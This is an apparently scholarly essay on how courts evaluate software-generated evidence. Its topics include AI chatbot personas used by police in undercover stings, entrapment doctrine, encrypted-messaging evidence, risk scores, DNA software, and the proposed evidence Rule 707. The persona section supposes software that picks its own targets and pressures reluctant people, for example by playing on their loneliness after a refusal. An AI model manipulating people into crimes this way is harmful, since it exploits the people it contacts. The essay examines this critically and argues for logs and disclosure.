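De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest other reforms, including random audits by fellow judges and specialist panels for technically complicated warrants. They doubt that requiring a minimum review time would help, because a judge could open the application and do something else until the time was up. In a fairly simple audit of the new form, a second judge would decide a random sample of applications without seeing the original decisions, and court staff would compare the results. They could also check whether judges refused more applications, or asked more questions, when the form showed a high error rate or no test. If the answers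 on the form didn't affect judges' decisions or questions, the form would have become more standard wording.

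## Judging transcripts of conversations run by software

A judge seems to need less help with a chat between a suspect and an AI persona than with a face match, because anyone can understand a message proposing a crime and the reply to it. On this argument, a judge needs no technical knowledge to assess the conversation if the police hand over all of it.

A complete transcript shows who first mentioned the crime, who kept returning to it and whether the suspect tried to back out. But it records only one conversation, and a program can hold thousands. To decide whether the police led the suspect into a crime they would not otherwise have committed, a judge may also need to know how the program chose the suspect, what its instructions were, and what happened when it tried the same approach on others.

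### What is known about Overwatch

The best-documented product of this kind is Overwatch, made by the New York company Massive Blue. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*, which draws on public records, reports that police departments near the Mexican border pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for it. The company says its "lifelike virtual agents" infiltrate criminal networks. Overwatch's intended targets include suspected drug and human traffickers, "college protesters" and "radicalized" political activists.

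Pinal County, Arizona, signed a $360,000 contract, which the state's Department of Public Safety paid for from a grant to prevent human trafficking. Liberty Nation, an opinion site that relies on WIRED's reporting, quotes terms that include round-the-clock monitoring of websites and social media and "up to 50 AI personas across 3 investigative categories". Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* puts the cost at nearly half a million dollars, without explaining the difference.

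Each persona has a life story, social media accounts and a generated profile picture. Malwarebytes' *The AI chatbot cop squad is here* (2025) describes "Heidi", a lonely, divorced 36-year-old activist, and "Jason", a shy teenager who likes anime and hiking. Other characters in the vendor's marketing include escorts, money launderers and people who extort money with sexual images.

Overwatch apparently helps choose its own targets. According to Criminal Legal News, it scans open social media and other channels for potential suspects, then adopts a persona to talk to them. Malwarebytes also describes both functions. Neither account mentions an officer who approves each target or message. If no officer does, the conversation starts before anyone has reviewed the software's choice of target, and the transcript will not show why it chose that person.

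When Kevin Cavanaugh, then an elected Pinal County supervisor, asked about the program, the chief deputy said he couldn't go into detail because "it's essentially trade secrets". Massive Blue's founder also declined to disclose "proprietary information" and said that disclosing it could endanger investigations and victims.

Despite the secrecy, agencies released some records. Jason Koebler, a co-founder of 404 Media, asked several of them for contracts, policies, explanations of the software and reports on cases that had used it. In Koebler's *Massive Blue (Cochise County Sheriff's Office)*, the sheriff's staff found 83 pages and sold him copies for $41.50. His *Massive Blue (Texas Department of Public Safety)* (2024) shows that the department released some records at once and others after a ruling from the state's attorney general. Pinal County sent two batches of files. *Massive Blue (Pinal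 County)* records an appeal over missing company presentations and email attachments. The county closed the appeal after Koebler did not answer its request to identify what was missing.

Overwatch had not led to any known arrests by the summer of 2024, according to 404 Media. Pinal County's sheriff said his office had made none after six months of use, though it was following a lead in an arson case. Malwarebytes reported in May 2025 that there were still none. WBUR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) describes the company behind Overwatch as offering personas to departments across the country.

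A transcript is unlikely to reach a criminal court unless someone is arrested, and some of these conversations may never be intended for court. The Marshall Project (2025) lists gathering intelligence on protesters and activists among the software's uses. The First Amendment protects peaceful protest, so a persona that befriends a student organiser may collect months of conversation that contains no crime and that no judge ever reads.

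### Stings in which an officer writes the messages

Police already use AI-generated images in stings where a human conducts the conversation. *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child* (Cole, 2026) uses an officer's affidavit to describe a case from Livonia, Michigan. McKailey Scott, an officer on an FBI task force, opened a dating app account with an AI-generated image of a teenage boy named "Caleb". The profile gave no age.

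A man wrote to Caleb first, and they moved to WhatsApp. Within minutes the man asked how old Caleb was. Scott answered that Caleb was 15, and the man replied that he was interested. They exchanged explicit messages for days and arranged to meet. Scott identified the man through his phone number and a Clearview face search, and police followed his car with Flock's cameras. Officers arrested him when he arrived. According to the affidavit, two hours after police booked him, he asked to speak to Scott and admitted everything.

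If the affidavit is accurate, this transcript is strong evidence. The man made contact, asked the persona's age and carried on after learning it. His arrival at the time and place arranged in the messages also corroborated Clearview's face match. The AI-generated photograph helped deceive him, but it did not suggest a crime or press him to commit one. A judge could assess nearly all of this without knowing how image generators work.

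Montana's Supreme Court heard a harder case in June 2026. An assistant police chief had used AI to make the person in a photograph look younger, posted the photograph on a hookup app, and then moved the conversation to text messages. Jeremy Yellen, the defence lawyer, argued that police had engineered the crime. He also complained that officers had arrested his client with long guns drawn, threatened him with obstruction charges to get into his phone, and earned overtime pay for running such stings. He asked the court to find "outrageous government conduct", a rarely successful defence based on the constitutional right to due process.

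According to Citizen Portal's *Justices question police tactics and 'outrageous government conduct' in online sting* (2026), an AI-written summary of the hearing, the state relied on the trial court's findings that the defendant had sent most of the messages and that officers had not induced the crime. The share of messages each side sent is a poor test of inducement, because one question from a persona can draw ten eager or anxious replies. The judge has to read what each side wrote. The justices took the case under advisement.

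Montana's courts have accepted chat logs as evidence for years. In *State v. Hantz* (2013), summarised on Justia, the Montana Supreme Court held that the trial judge had properly authenticated long chat logs between the defendant and a deputy who posed as a 14-year-old girl. Authentication means showing that a record is what the prosecution claims it is. A deputy who typed the messages can testify from memory that the log is genuine, and the defence can ask why he wrote a particular line. Someone who supervised 50 AI personas could explain how the system stores its messages, but might never have read the conversation before the arrest.

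A judge does not usually see such a conversation while it is still going on. Justia's *State v. Staker* summarises a 2021 decision about a sting that police ran without a warrant. The decision let prosecutors use text messages between a suspect and "Lily", an undercover officer behind a fake advertisement for sexual services. Under that approach, a judge might not read a persona's messages until police want to arrest someone or search a home.

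### Entrapment in America and incitement in Europe

Police may give someone an opportunity to commit a crime, but they may not talk an otherwise unwilling person into it. Under American federal law, entrapment depends on whether the government induced the crime, for instance by repeated requests or appeals to sympathy, and whether the defendant was predisposed, meaning ready to commit it before agents approached him. Once there is evidence of inducement, the prosecution must prove predisposition beyond reasonable doubt, usually to a jury.

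The U.S. Supreme Court applied this test to an early form of mass contact in *Jacobson v. United States* (1992). Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, had bought magazines with pictures of naked boys when that was legal. Over the next 26 months, two government agencies wrote to him through five invented organisations and a fictitious pen pal. Some of the letters presented such purchases as a stand against censorship. He eventually ordered an illegal magazine. The court overturned his conviction because the prosecution had not shown that he was ready to break the law before the letters began.

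Jacobson's defence depended on the letters that preceded his order, and on the fact that the search of his home found no illegal material except what the government had sent. A reader who saw only the order form would have thought the case simple. An AI persona could run a similar correspondence with thousands of people at little cost, and could continue however often they refused.

Some American states use a different test, based on whether the police's conduct would lead a normally law-abiding person to commit the crime. The European Court of Human Rights also focuses on what the police did. In *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998), two undercover officers had asked a man to get them heroin, although he had no criminal record and police had not been investigating him. He bought some from a third person. The court held that the officers had gone beyond investigating in an "essentially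 passive manner" and had incited the crime, and that nothing suggested he would have committed it otherwise.

Later European rulings set out what a judge should examine. Police should have objective reasons to suspect someone before approaching them. They should join a crime already under way, and should not renew an offer after a refusal, raise the price to tempt the person or play on their compassion. Unless a claim of incitement is wholly improbable, the prosecution must disprove it. A court that finds incitement must exclude the resulting evidence or take a step with similar consequences.

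Livonia's case looks fairly safe from an entrapment claim under either the American or the European approach, since the man wrote first and continued after learning the persona's age. The approaches differ when a persona writes to strangers. An American prosecutor could argue that someone who agreed at once must have been predisposed. A European court would also ask why police had contacted him, and the fact that software selected him would not count as objective suspicion unless someone could explain what the software had found.

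### What one transcript proves and omits

The table assumes that the police have disclosed the defendant's entire conversation and nothing else.

| Question for the judge | Does the transcript answer it? | Other records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Who raised the crime? | Yes, if it begins with the first contact | Messages on any earlier app |
| Who pressed after a refusal? | Yes | Instructions, to see whether anyone planned the pressure |
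| Why did police contact this person? | No | The flag and the data behind it |
| Has anyone removed messages? | Not reliably | The suspect's phone and the platform's records |
| How did other people respond to the same approach? | No | Logs of the other conversations |

A transcript may not show who first raised the subject of sex. In both Livonia and Montana, the conversation started on one app and continued elsewhere. A transcript from the second app alone could show a man raising the subject when the persona had already raised it on the first.

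The model's instructions are important because they can show whether a remark was accidental or planned. Suppose a man stops replying and the persona writes, "I thought you cared about me." One such message might be an accident. If someone instructed the model to appeal to the loneliness of anyone who went quiet, that person planned the pressure, and the defence can call them as a witness. The instructions can also help the police, for example by showing that officers told the persona never to mention a crime first and to stop after a refusal.

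The software's instructions are written in ordinary language, so reading them takes no more technical skill than reading the chat. The model version is harder to interpret. Companies replace their models often, and a new one may behave differently under the same instructions. A courtroom demonstration of the current product would therefore be weak evidence of how a persona behaved on an earlier model.

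An expert who had the original model and instructions could run a better test, a validation study of the persona. Volunteers would play reluctant suspects in a few hundred new conversations, and the expert would count how often the persona raised the crime first or persisted after a refusal. The words would differ every time, but the counts would show how the persona tends to behave. They might also show whether a transcript with no pressure in it was typical of the system or an exception.

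Deleted messages are a simpler problem in principle. Criminal Legal News asks whether Overwatch's logs carry digital signatures that would reveal tampering, and whether detectives can leave out some of the exchanges. The defence may have its own copy of a conversation on the suspect's phone. But one of Massive Blue's personas can use Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, so the police log may be the only copy left. The suspect's phone also has no record of the persona's conversations with other people.

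### Twenty thousand conversations

An invented example shows why those other people matter. Suppose a police force runs 50 personas for a year and each contacts 400 people, or 20,000 in all. Twenty of these people were already looking for a chance to commit the crime, and all 20 take it. Of the remaining 19,980, about 100 people (0.5%) give in, but only after the persona has pressed them.

The police now have 120 incriminating transcripts. Of these, 100 come from people who would not have committed the crime without pressure, even though 99.5% of such people resisted. A small error rate produces many errors when it applies to many people, as in a face search of a large database.

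If the prosecution shows the court only the last ten messages of each conversation, in which the suspect agrees to the crime and settles the details, the two groups will look much the same. All 120 people said yes, and many of those who needed persuading may sound keen by the end. A judge who has only these excerpts cannot do better than the starting odds of one in six.

A judge with the full logs can look for cases in which the persona raised the crime and renewed the request after a refusal. This will not sort people perfectly, because someone who wants to commit a crime may refuse at first if he suspects a trap, and a lonely person may yield to pressure that never includes an explicit request. Suppose the logs show a renewed request in 90 of the 100 pressured cases and in 4 of the other 20.

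| Method | Already seeking the crime | Yielded only to pressure | Share already seeking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge sees only excerpts | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| Judge sees full logs and sets aside cases with renewed requests | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| Police contact only 200 people whom they already suspect | 20 | 0.9 | 96% |

The last row assumes that the 200 suspects include all 20 people who were seeking the crime, which favors the police. Even so, it suggests that choosing targets well can help more than reviewing transcripts afterwards. The European requirement of prior suspicion therefore has a statistical advantage as well as a moral one, because it keeps most of the people who might give in out of the operation.

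A prosecutor could argue that if 99.5% of ordinary people resisted the persona, perhaps the few who gave in were not ordinary. This argument has some force in states that ask how a normally law-abiding person would have reacted. It is weaker under the predisposition test, because people can be lonelier, younger or more eager to please than the majority without having been ready to commit a crime. The number of refusals cannot show why a particular defendant gave in. The judge has to decide that from the defendant's own conversation and from what police knew about him before it began.

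Full logs also take time to read. Utah's judges typically decided warrant applications in about three minutes, whereas a chat lasting several days could take hours. An officer will inevitably quote selected messages in an affidavit, but could at least attach the whole log and mark the first contact, the first mention of the crime, every refusal, and the message that followed each refusal.

### EncroChat and ByLock

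Courts have more experience with messages that police or intelligence agencies obtained by secret methods. EncroChat sold phones with encrypted messaging, which many criminals used. In spring 2020 French police, with a court's authorisation, installed software on the phones to copy messages, and it collected them from about 32,000 users in 122 countries. German police received the data from phones in Germany. France treated how the software worked as a defence secret, so defendants could not learn exactly how it had collected their messages.

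A Berlin court trying one of the German users asked the CJEU how EU law on sharing evidence applied. In *M.N. (EncroChat)*, case C‑670/22 (2024), the CJEU held that a German prosecutor did not need a judge's approval to request data that France already held, if a prosecutor could order a similar transfer within Germany. The CJEU did not require German authorities to re-examine the French operation before requesting the results.

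Under the ruling, a criminal court must disregard the evidence if the defendant cannot "comment effectively" on it and it is also likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact. A judge could therefore consider messages that the defendant had no good way to test if they played a minor part alongside, for example, seized drugs and fingerprints, but would have to disregard them if they were the whole case.

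The European Court of Human Rights considered a more extreme case in *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). Turkish courts had convicted a teacher of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation, mainly because they concluded that he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. Turkey's intelligence agency had obtained data from the app's server. The Turkish courts treated use of the app as almost automatic proof of membership, whatever the messages contained.

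The data could mislead even where it accurately recorded a connection. In December 2017, prosecutors in Ankara acknowledged that other apps had connected 11,480 phone numbers to ByLock's servers without their users' knowledge, so these people appeared in the data although they had not chosen to use ByLock. Discovering this took a technical investigation of how the entries got there, because even a careful reader could not have told from the list of connections.

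The European court found the trial unfair because of how the Turkish courts had dealt with the teacher's objections. They had not explained why he could not have the raw data that concerned him, had not responded to his request for an independent examination, and had not properly addressed his doubts about whether the evidence was reliable. The European court did not rule out the evidence for coming from an intelligence agency, and it accepted that a defendant's right to see evidence has limits. It also found that convicting him almost automatically for using the app violated the rule against punishment without a clear basis in law. A Turkish court convicted him again at a retrial in 2024.

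Under both rulings, judges must decide whether the defendant had a realistic chance to test the data, which may mean giving an independent expert access to it. Judges do not need to understand hacking or server records themselves. The defence does part of the technical work, and a judge who knows little about software can still notice that nobody has answered a reasonable request.

These precedents apply only partly to AI personas. The EncroChat ruling interprets an EU directive on cross-border evidence, so it would not directly govern a domestic sting. EncroChat's users also wrote to each other while the police intercepted their messages, so the main dispute was whether the record was lawful, genuine and complete. With an AI persona, police software writes one side of the conversation. The software's instructions may help cause the crime, so the case for disclosing them is stronger than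 the case for disclosing how a phone was tapped.

### Keeping the full logs

California's rule on keeping the first AI draft of a police report does not cover undercover chats. A retention rule for personas could require police to keep:

- the reason they contacted each person, including any flag and the data behind it;
- the model's version, settings and instructions, with the date of every change;
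- every message from the first contact onwards, including deleted ones, and any edits an officer made;
- the other conversations held under the same instructions, including those that led nowhere.

Storing the conversations would cost very little. If each of the 20,000 conversations in the example had 50 messages of 200 characters, the text would take up about 200 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Pictures and videos would take more room.

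A standard technique for detecting tampering is to calculate a short code, called a hash, from each message and the hash of the message before it. Changing or removing one message then changes every later hash. If police filed the latest hash with a court every evening, they could not rewrite an old conversation without detection. The method does not detect messages that the software failed to record, so an expert should still compare the log with the suspect's phone where possible.

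Privacy is a more serious objection than cost. In the example, police would be keeping private conversations between an invented person and 19,880 people who did nothing incriminating. Some of those people might be protesters whom police had no good reason to contact. Police should keep these logs separate from their intelligence files and replace names with numbers. A court or an independent body could hold the key that links numbers to names, and police could be required to delete the logs by a fixed deadline once trials and appeals are over.

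Police may also object that disclosing a persona's instructions would help criminals recognise it. A judge can limit that risk by letting defence lawyers and their expert read the instructions under an order not to share them. Whether courts should also order companies to disclose source code is a separate question, but the instructions and logs would often be more useful for deciding whether there was entrapment.

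The police could give the judge a one-page summary of how many people the personas contacted, how many replied, who raised the crime in each incriminating conversation, and how often the persona continued after a refusal, so the judge would not have to read 20,000 chats. The defence expert could check a random sample against the logs. If the police had not kept the logs and the persona's messages were the main evidence, a court could follow the reasoning in *M.N.* and refuse to rely on those messages.

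## Whether judges understand technical evidence, and what they do when they do not

Error rates help a judge only if the judge understands them. American judges have had to work with them since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the U.S. Supreme Court told federal trial judges to keep unreliable scientific evidence from juries. The court suggested they ask whether anyone has tested the expert's theory, how often the method errs, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether the field accepts it. Many states later adopted similar tests.

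### What judges know about error rates

The best-known study, *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001), surveyed a national sample of 400 state judges. Most supported screening expert evidence, but few could explain how to apply the harder parts of the *Daubert* test for admitting it. Only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the principle that a scientific claim must be open to a test that could prove it wrong, and only 4% clearly understood error rates. Gatowski and colleagues concluded that the judges had learned the rhetoric of *Daubert* more than its substance.

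Explaining a concept to an interviewer is harder than using it. A judge who cannot define an error rate may still see the problem with a program that picks the wrong person in one search out of five. Showing judges a bad study and seeing whether they notice its flaws reveals more than asking them to define terms.

In *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, Kovera and McAuliff (2000) gave judges descriptions of an expert's research. Some judges read about a sound study and others about a flawed one. Only 17% would have admitted the evidence, and neither the quality of the study nor its publication in a peer-reviewed journal affected that figure. These judges would have excluded good research about as readily as bad. In the terms used earlier for face matching, they had a strict criterion and a sensitivity close to zero.

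Scientific training helped a little. Trained judges rated the well-designed study more highly than untrained judges did, and were less impressed by a study with a confound (a second difference between two groups that could explain the result). Training did not help them notice a missing control group or an experimenter who might have influenced the results.

Judges usually rely on lawyers to point out such flaws, and on jurors to weigh the evidence that is admitted. In later research by Kovera and McAuliff, the flaws had no effect on whether lawyers would try to exclude a study. For *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias* (2008), McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez gave 248 people eligible for jury service a summary of a trial. The participants rated a study lower when it had no control group, but did not notice the other flaws.

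Judges became stricter after *Daubert*. *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox* describes research by Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill, who read reported court opinions. The chance that a judge would have to consider an expert's reliability was between 68% and 71% in the four years before the ruling, and between 76% and 89% in the four years after it. Judges also found experts unreliable more often after the ruling. But the research covered civil cases with written opinions, and a higher rejection rate does not show that judges rejected the right experts.

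In 2000, Ulrich Hoffrage and colleagues gave German law students and legal professionals criminal cases that turned on a DNA match. When the statistics were given as probabilities, 13% of the professionals and under 1% of the students correctly worked out how likely it was that the DNA came from the defendant. Those figures rose to 68% and 44% when the same statistics were given as counts of people, with no teaching in statistics in between. This supports putting "about ten innocent people" on the warrant form proposed earlier, and it suggests that better forms could remedy some of the ignorance Gatowski found.

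Recent surveys have asked judges about AI, but not whether they can evaluate it. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges, including 177 of the magistrate judges who handle most federal warrant applications. Of the 502, 112 replied, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). More than 60% had used an AI tool for work at least once, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, according to Bloomberg Law's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). A judge who has used a chatbot for legal research may have seen it invent a precedent, but would not have learned from that about the false-match rate of a face search.

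### What judges do with risk scores

The most detailed evidence on how judges treat a program's output comes from sentencing and bail. In 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for nonviolent offenders. Its legislature wanted a quarter of those bound for prison or jail to receive other punishments instead, and the score identified the people least likely to reoffend. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac compared sentences before and after the change.

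Judges did respond to the scores, giving longer sentences than before to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But they often departed from the recommendations, especially for young defendants. Youth raises the score because young people reoffend more, whereas many judges see it as a reason for mercy. Overall, Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable fall in either imprisonment or reoffending. In their simulations, judges who strictly followed the scores locked up fewer people but treated the young more harshly.

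Virginia's score came from a short worksheet that any judge could read, which added up points for facts such as age, sex and criminal record. The judges who overrode the score therefore understood how it worked but disagreed with its designers about the purpose of a sentence.

Dane County, Wisconsin, provided a stronger test because judges there received a score in randomly chosen cases. The score came from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine facts about an arrested person to predict whether they will miss court or commit another crime if released. Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, and the judge had received the assessment in about half of them.

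The assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards. It may have led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores, but Imai's team called this evidence only suggestive. In a later analysis of the same trial, members of the team found that the assessment did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that decisions made by the algorithm alone would have been less accurate than the judge's.

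These results suggest that judges do not simply obey risk scores, but they do not show that judges correct the scores' mistakes, because a judge who ignores a score also ignores it when it is right. Judges may also use scores selectively. Jennifer Skeem and colleagues gave 340 judges an invented case in which the defendant was either poor or fairly well off. Adding the same risk assessment made judges less likely to imprison the richer defendant and more likely to imprison the poorer one. This resembles the selective adherence found in experiments with police officers.

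How judges treat risk scores in bail and sentencing is only a partial guide to how they treat automated policing, for three reasons. A sentencing judge has the defendant in the room and a lawyer who can dispute the score, while a warrant judge hears only from the police. Judges also have long experience of deciding who seems dangerous, so they can weigh a risk score against their own view. Few have their own view on whether a blurred face belongs to a particular man, so they may defer more to a match than to a risk score. Finally, a judge who is given a risk score still has to make a choice of values, such as how much mercy to show the young. Whether the man in the picture is the suspect is a question of fact, and a judge who rejects a correct match out of general scepticism has made a mistake.

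### Wisconsin's warnings

Sometimes neither the judge nor the defence can see how the program works. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin case discussed earlier, the sentencing judge had a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated Eric Loomis a high risk. The program's maker treated the weight given to each answer as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score without knowing how the program calculated it.

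In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided that the defendant could check enough of his COMPAS risk score. Much of the input came from his own answers and public records, so he could correct any errors in it. For the rest, the court required every COMPAS report given to a sentencing judge in Wisconsin to include warnings that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies had raised concerns about bias against minorities, and that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population.

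The fourth warning is odd because a judge learns from it that the most important test is missing, but can still use the score. Warnings did not make people more accurate in the face-matching experiments.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked lawyers for both sides how the program worked and had got few answers. The company was best placed to explain it and had offered to file a brief, but the majority refused to accept one. The court therefore set conditions for using a program that it knew it did not understand. The company had a commercial interest in how the program was explained, but a court can take that into account.

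### New Jersey's orders to disclose

Two New Jersey appeals had the opposite outcome. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), prosecutors in a murder case relied on TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixtures of DNA from several people. It estimates how much more likely the mixture is if the defendant contributed to it than if he did not. The defence wanted its expert to read the source code, the instructions its programmers wrote. The company that makes TrueAllele offered access only on strict terms, and said that reading all 170,000 lines would take one person about eight and a half years.

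The appeal court ordered access under a protective order, which bars the expert from sharing what he sees. TrueAllele had passed a number of validation studies, but the company's founder had co-written several, and the judges wanted someone independent to be able to examine the program. They pointed out that outside reviewers had found mistakes in similar programs. For example, a federal judge had ordered New York City's crime laboratory to disclose the code of its own DNA program. A defence expert then discovered that the program discarded some data in a way that users would not have known about, though the laboratory stood by its results.

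In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), the police had video of an armed robbery in West New York, New Jersey. A state centre searched for the robber's face and found nothing, so detectives sent the footage to the New York Police Department. Its search produced Francisco Arteaga as a possible match, and two witnesses then picked him out of photo line-ups. Prosecutors did not plan to mention the search at trial, and argued that the defence did not need its details.

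The appeal court disagreed and ordered disclosure of information about the software and its error rates, the original picture and any edited versions, and the analyst's qualifications. The judges admitted that the technology was new to them. They reasoned that nobody could tell whether the information would help Arteaga until his lawyers had seen it. The New Jersey judges needed less technical knowledge than the Wisconsin justices in *Loomis*, because they were deciding only who should be allowed to examine a program, rather than how far to trust it.

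In a case like Arteaga's, disclosing details of the search may have helped the defence more than disclosing the software's code would have. Most of what his lawyers asked for concerned the particular search, and it was in the search that detectives made mistakes in the Lipps case. The line-ups in Arteaga's case also depended on the match, as Robert Williams's had in Detroit, and a jury that knew nothing about the search could not have given them less weight for that reason.

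### The trouble with Cybercheck

When judges do not ask for evidence that a program is accurate, juries can hear its results without that evidence. This happened with Cybercheck, an online tracing program. Its founder, Adam Mosher, told an Ohio court that it was 98.2% accurate but gave no source. Juries in Akron convicted defendants after hearing him testify about its results, though they heard other evidence too.

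According to press reports from 2024, the defence in another Akron murder case noticed that a Cybercheck report put the defendant at the scene 18 days after the shooting. A second, nearly identical report gave the day of the shooting instead. Mosher would not disclose the software's code, and the judge barred the evidence. In other states, prosecutors withdrew Cybercheck reports once defence lawyers challenged them.

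The software was the same each time, and the judges presumably had similar training. The difference was that a lawyer compared two dates and asked for records. A judge can also easily challenge an accuracy figure that has no study behind it by asking how many cases the company tested, who chose them, and how it knew the right answers. This is why comparing the software to an informant is useful, since judges have always been able to ask about an informant's track record.

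### England's presumption that computers work

English law puts the burden on whoever challenges computer evidence. From 1984, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this impractical, and Parliament abolished the requirement from 2000. Courts went back to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not.

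This suited the Post Office, which could prosecute its own cases. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran local branches were convicted of theft, false accounting and similar offences after Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, showed money missing. To rebut the presumption, a defendant needed evidence of faults, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of those faults. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, had an expert, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for more data about Horizon, but the trial went ahead without it. In 2010 a jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

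Nine years later, the High Court heard a civil claim by hundreds of branch operators. This time experts for both sides could study Fujitsu's logs of known errors. Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024.

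Misra's jury and Fraser considered essentially the same system, and both heard from experts, but only Fraser had the error logs. Access to evidence mattered more than technical understanding here, as it did with ByLock, where somebody had to investigate the server data to find the people it wrongly included.

The presumption's share of the blame is debatable. The Court of Appeal concentrated on the Post Office's failure to investigate and to disclose what it knew, and a prosecutor who hides evidence can mislead a court under any rule. But without the presumption, the Post Office would have had to prove that Horizon was reliable, and somebody would have had to look at the error logs before the trial.

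In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on reforming the presumption that computers work correctly. It suggested treating software-generated evidence differently from ordinary digital material, such as text messages and photographs, so that prosecutors would not have to prove that every phone works. The consultation closed that April, and no replacement for the presumption appears to be in force. Until there is one, an English defendant who disputes a face match or a plate reader's alert starts at a disadvantage if the case depends on the software's output.

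### The American rule that stalled

American federal courts already require an expert witness who relies on AI to show that it is reliable, under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The rules leave a gap when the witness is not an expert. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty (summary reproduced in Solum 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*).

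The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules tried to address this problem with a new Rule 707. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who testifies about a facial recognition result but merely "pressed the button". Under Rule 707, prosecutors would have to meet the same standard for that result as for an expert's conclusion.

In May 2025 the committee voted 8–1 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department opposed, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Of the written comments received by the February 2026 deadline, Furman counts three that supported the draft as it stood, 27 that wanted changes and 27 that opposed it. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" evidence was far too broad. Some feared the rule would let prosecutors introduce AI evidence without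 an expert, which it was meant to make harder.

The Justice Department told the committee that the problem had not yet appeared in court and that judges could handle it with their existing powers. But Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, said that her colleagues were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished programs that copy a phone's contents, which may not need an expert, from AI tools that look for patterns in those contents or infer relationships from them. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that lawyers in civil and criminal practice had warned that judges were accepting AI evidence at face value.

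A shortage of reported rulings does not settle this dispute, because courts do not rule on results that nobody challenges. The committee had a survey in which only 15 of 931 federal judges reported a challenge to a suspected deepfake, a convincing fake recording or image made with AI. But the survey did not cover genuine AI output, such as a face match, so it cannot show how often judges accept such output without an expert.

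In May 2026 the committee preferred a revised draft but did not send it out for comment. The revision covers "artificial intelligence" and would require the party offering the evidence to notify the other side in advance. That party would ordinarily also have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

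The draft's explanatory note is the fullest official list so far of what a judge should look for. It tells judges to consider:

- whether the training data represents the population in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the tool in circumstances similar to the case;
- what records the system keeps, and whether somebody could reproduce the result;
- whether organisations independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether the other side can get access to it.

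The note advises judges to find a system unreliable in most cases if nobody can explain how it reached its result. But an expert could overcome that presumption by describing how developers trained the system and showing, for instance through validation studies, that it rarely errs. This is close to the U.S. Supreme Court's approach to Aldo the drug dog, and it would let judges find a well-tested face-matching program reliable even if nobody can explain its results.

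The draft rule may never become law. At a meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026, invited experts struggled to distinguish AI from ordinary software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley (2026) reported on 3 November in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Before that, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

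Rule 707 would have had a limited effect on policing anyway. The Federal Rules of Evidence, apart from those on privilege, do not apply when a judge issues a warrant, sets bail or passes sentence. The rule would have applied to a face match that prosecutors showed to a jury, but not to one that led police to a suspect and was never used at trial.

### Three things a judge might need to know

People arguing over whether judges "understand" a tool tend to conflate how it works, how often it errs in similar cases, and whether the police used it properly in the case before the court. A judge can know any one of these without knowing the others.

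Knowing how a tool works is most useful when people wrote its rules. A programmer can find errors in TrueAllele's code, or in a rule that flags drivers who visit a border town at night, and explain them to a judge. With a pattern alert, the judge also needs to know the rule to decide whether matching it is a good reason for suspicion at all. A neural network's code shows how developers trained and ran it, but not why it gave two faces a similarity score of 0.7. An expert would learn more by running new pictures through the same version of the software than by reading the code.

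Error rates matter for every tool, and judges can easily misread them, for example by applying an average rate to a case that is harder than average. Suppose a program errs on 1% of clear pictures and 11% of blurred ones, and nine-tenths of the pictures in a test were clear. The published error rate would be 2%, but the rate for a blurred still from a shop camera would be 11%, more than five times as high. The draft note's reference to circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand" is meant to prevent this mistake.

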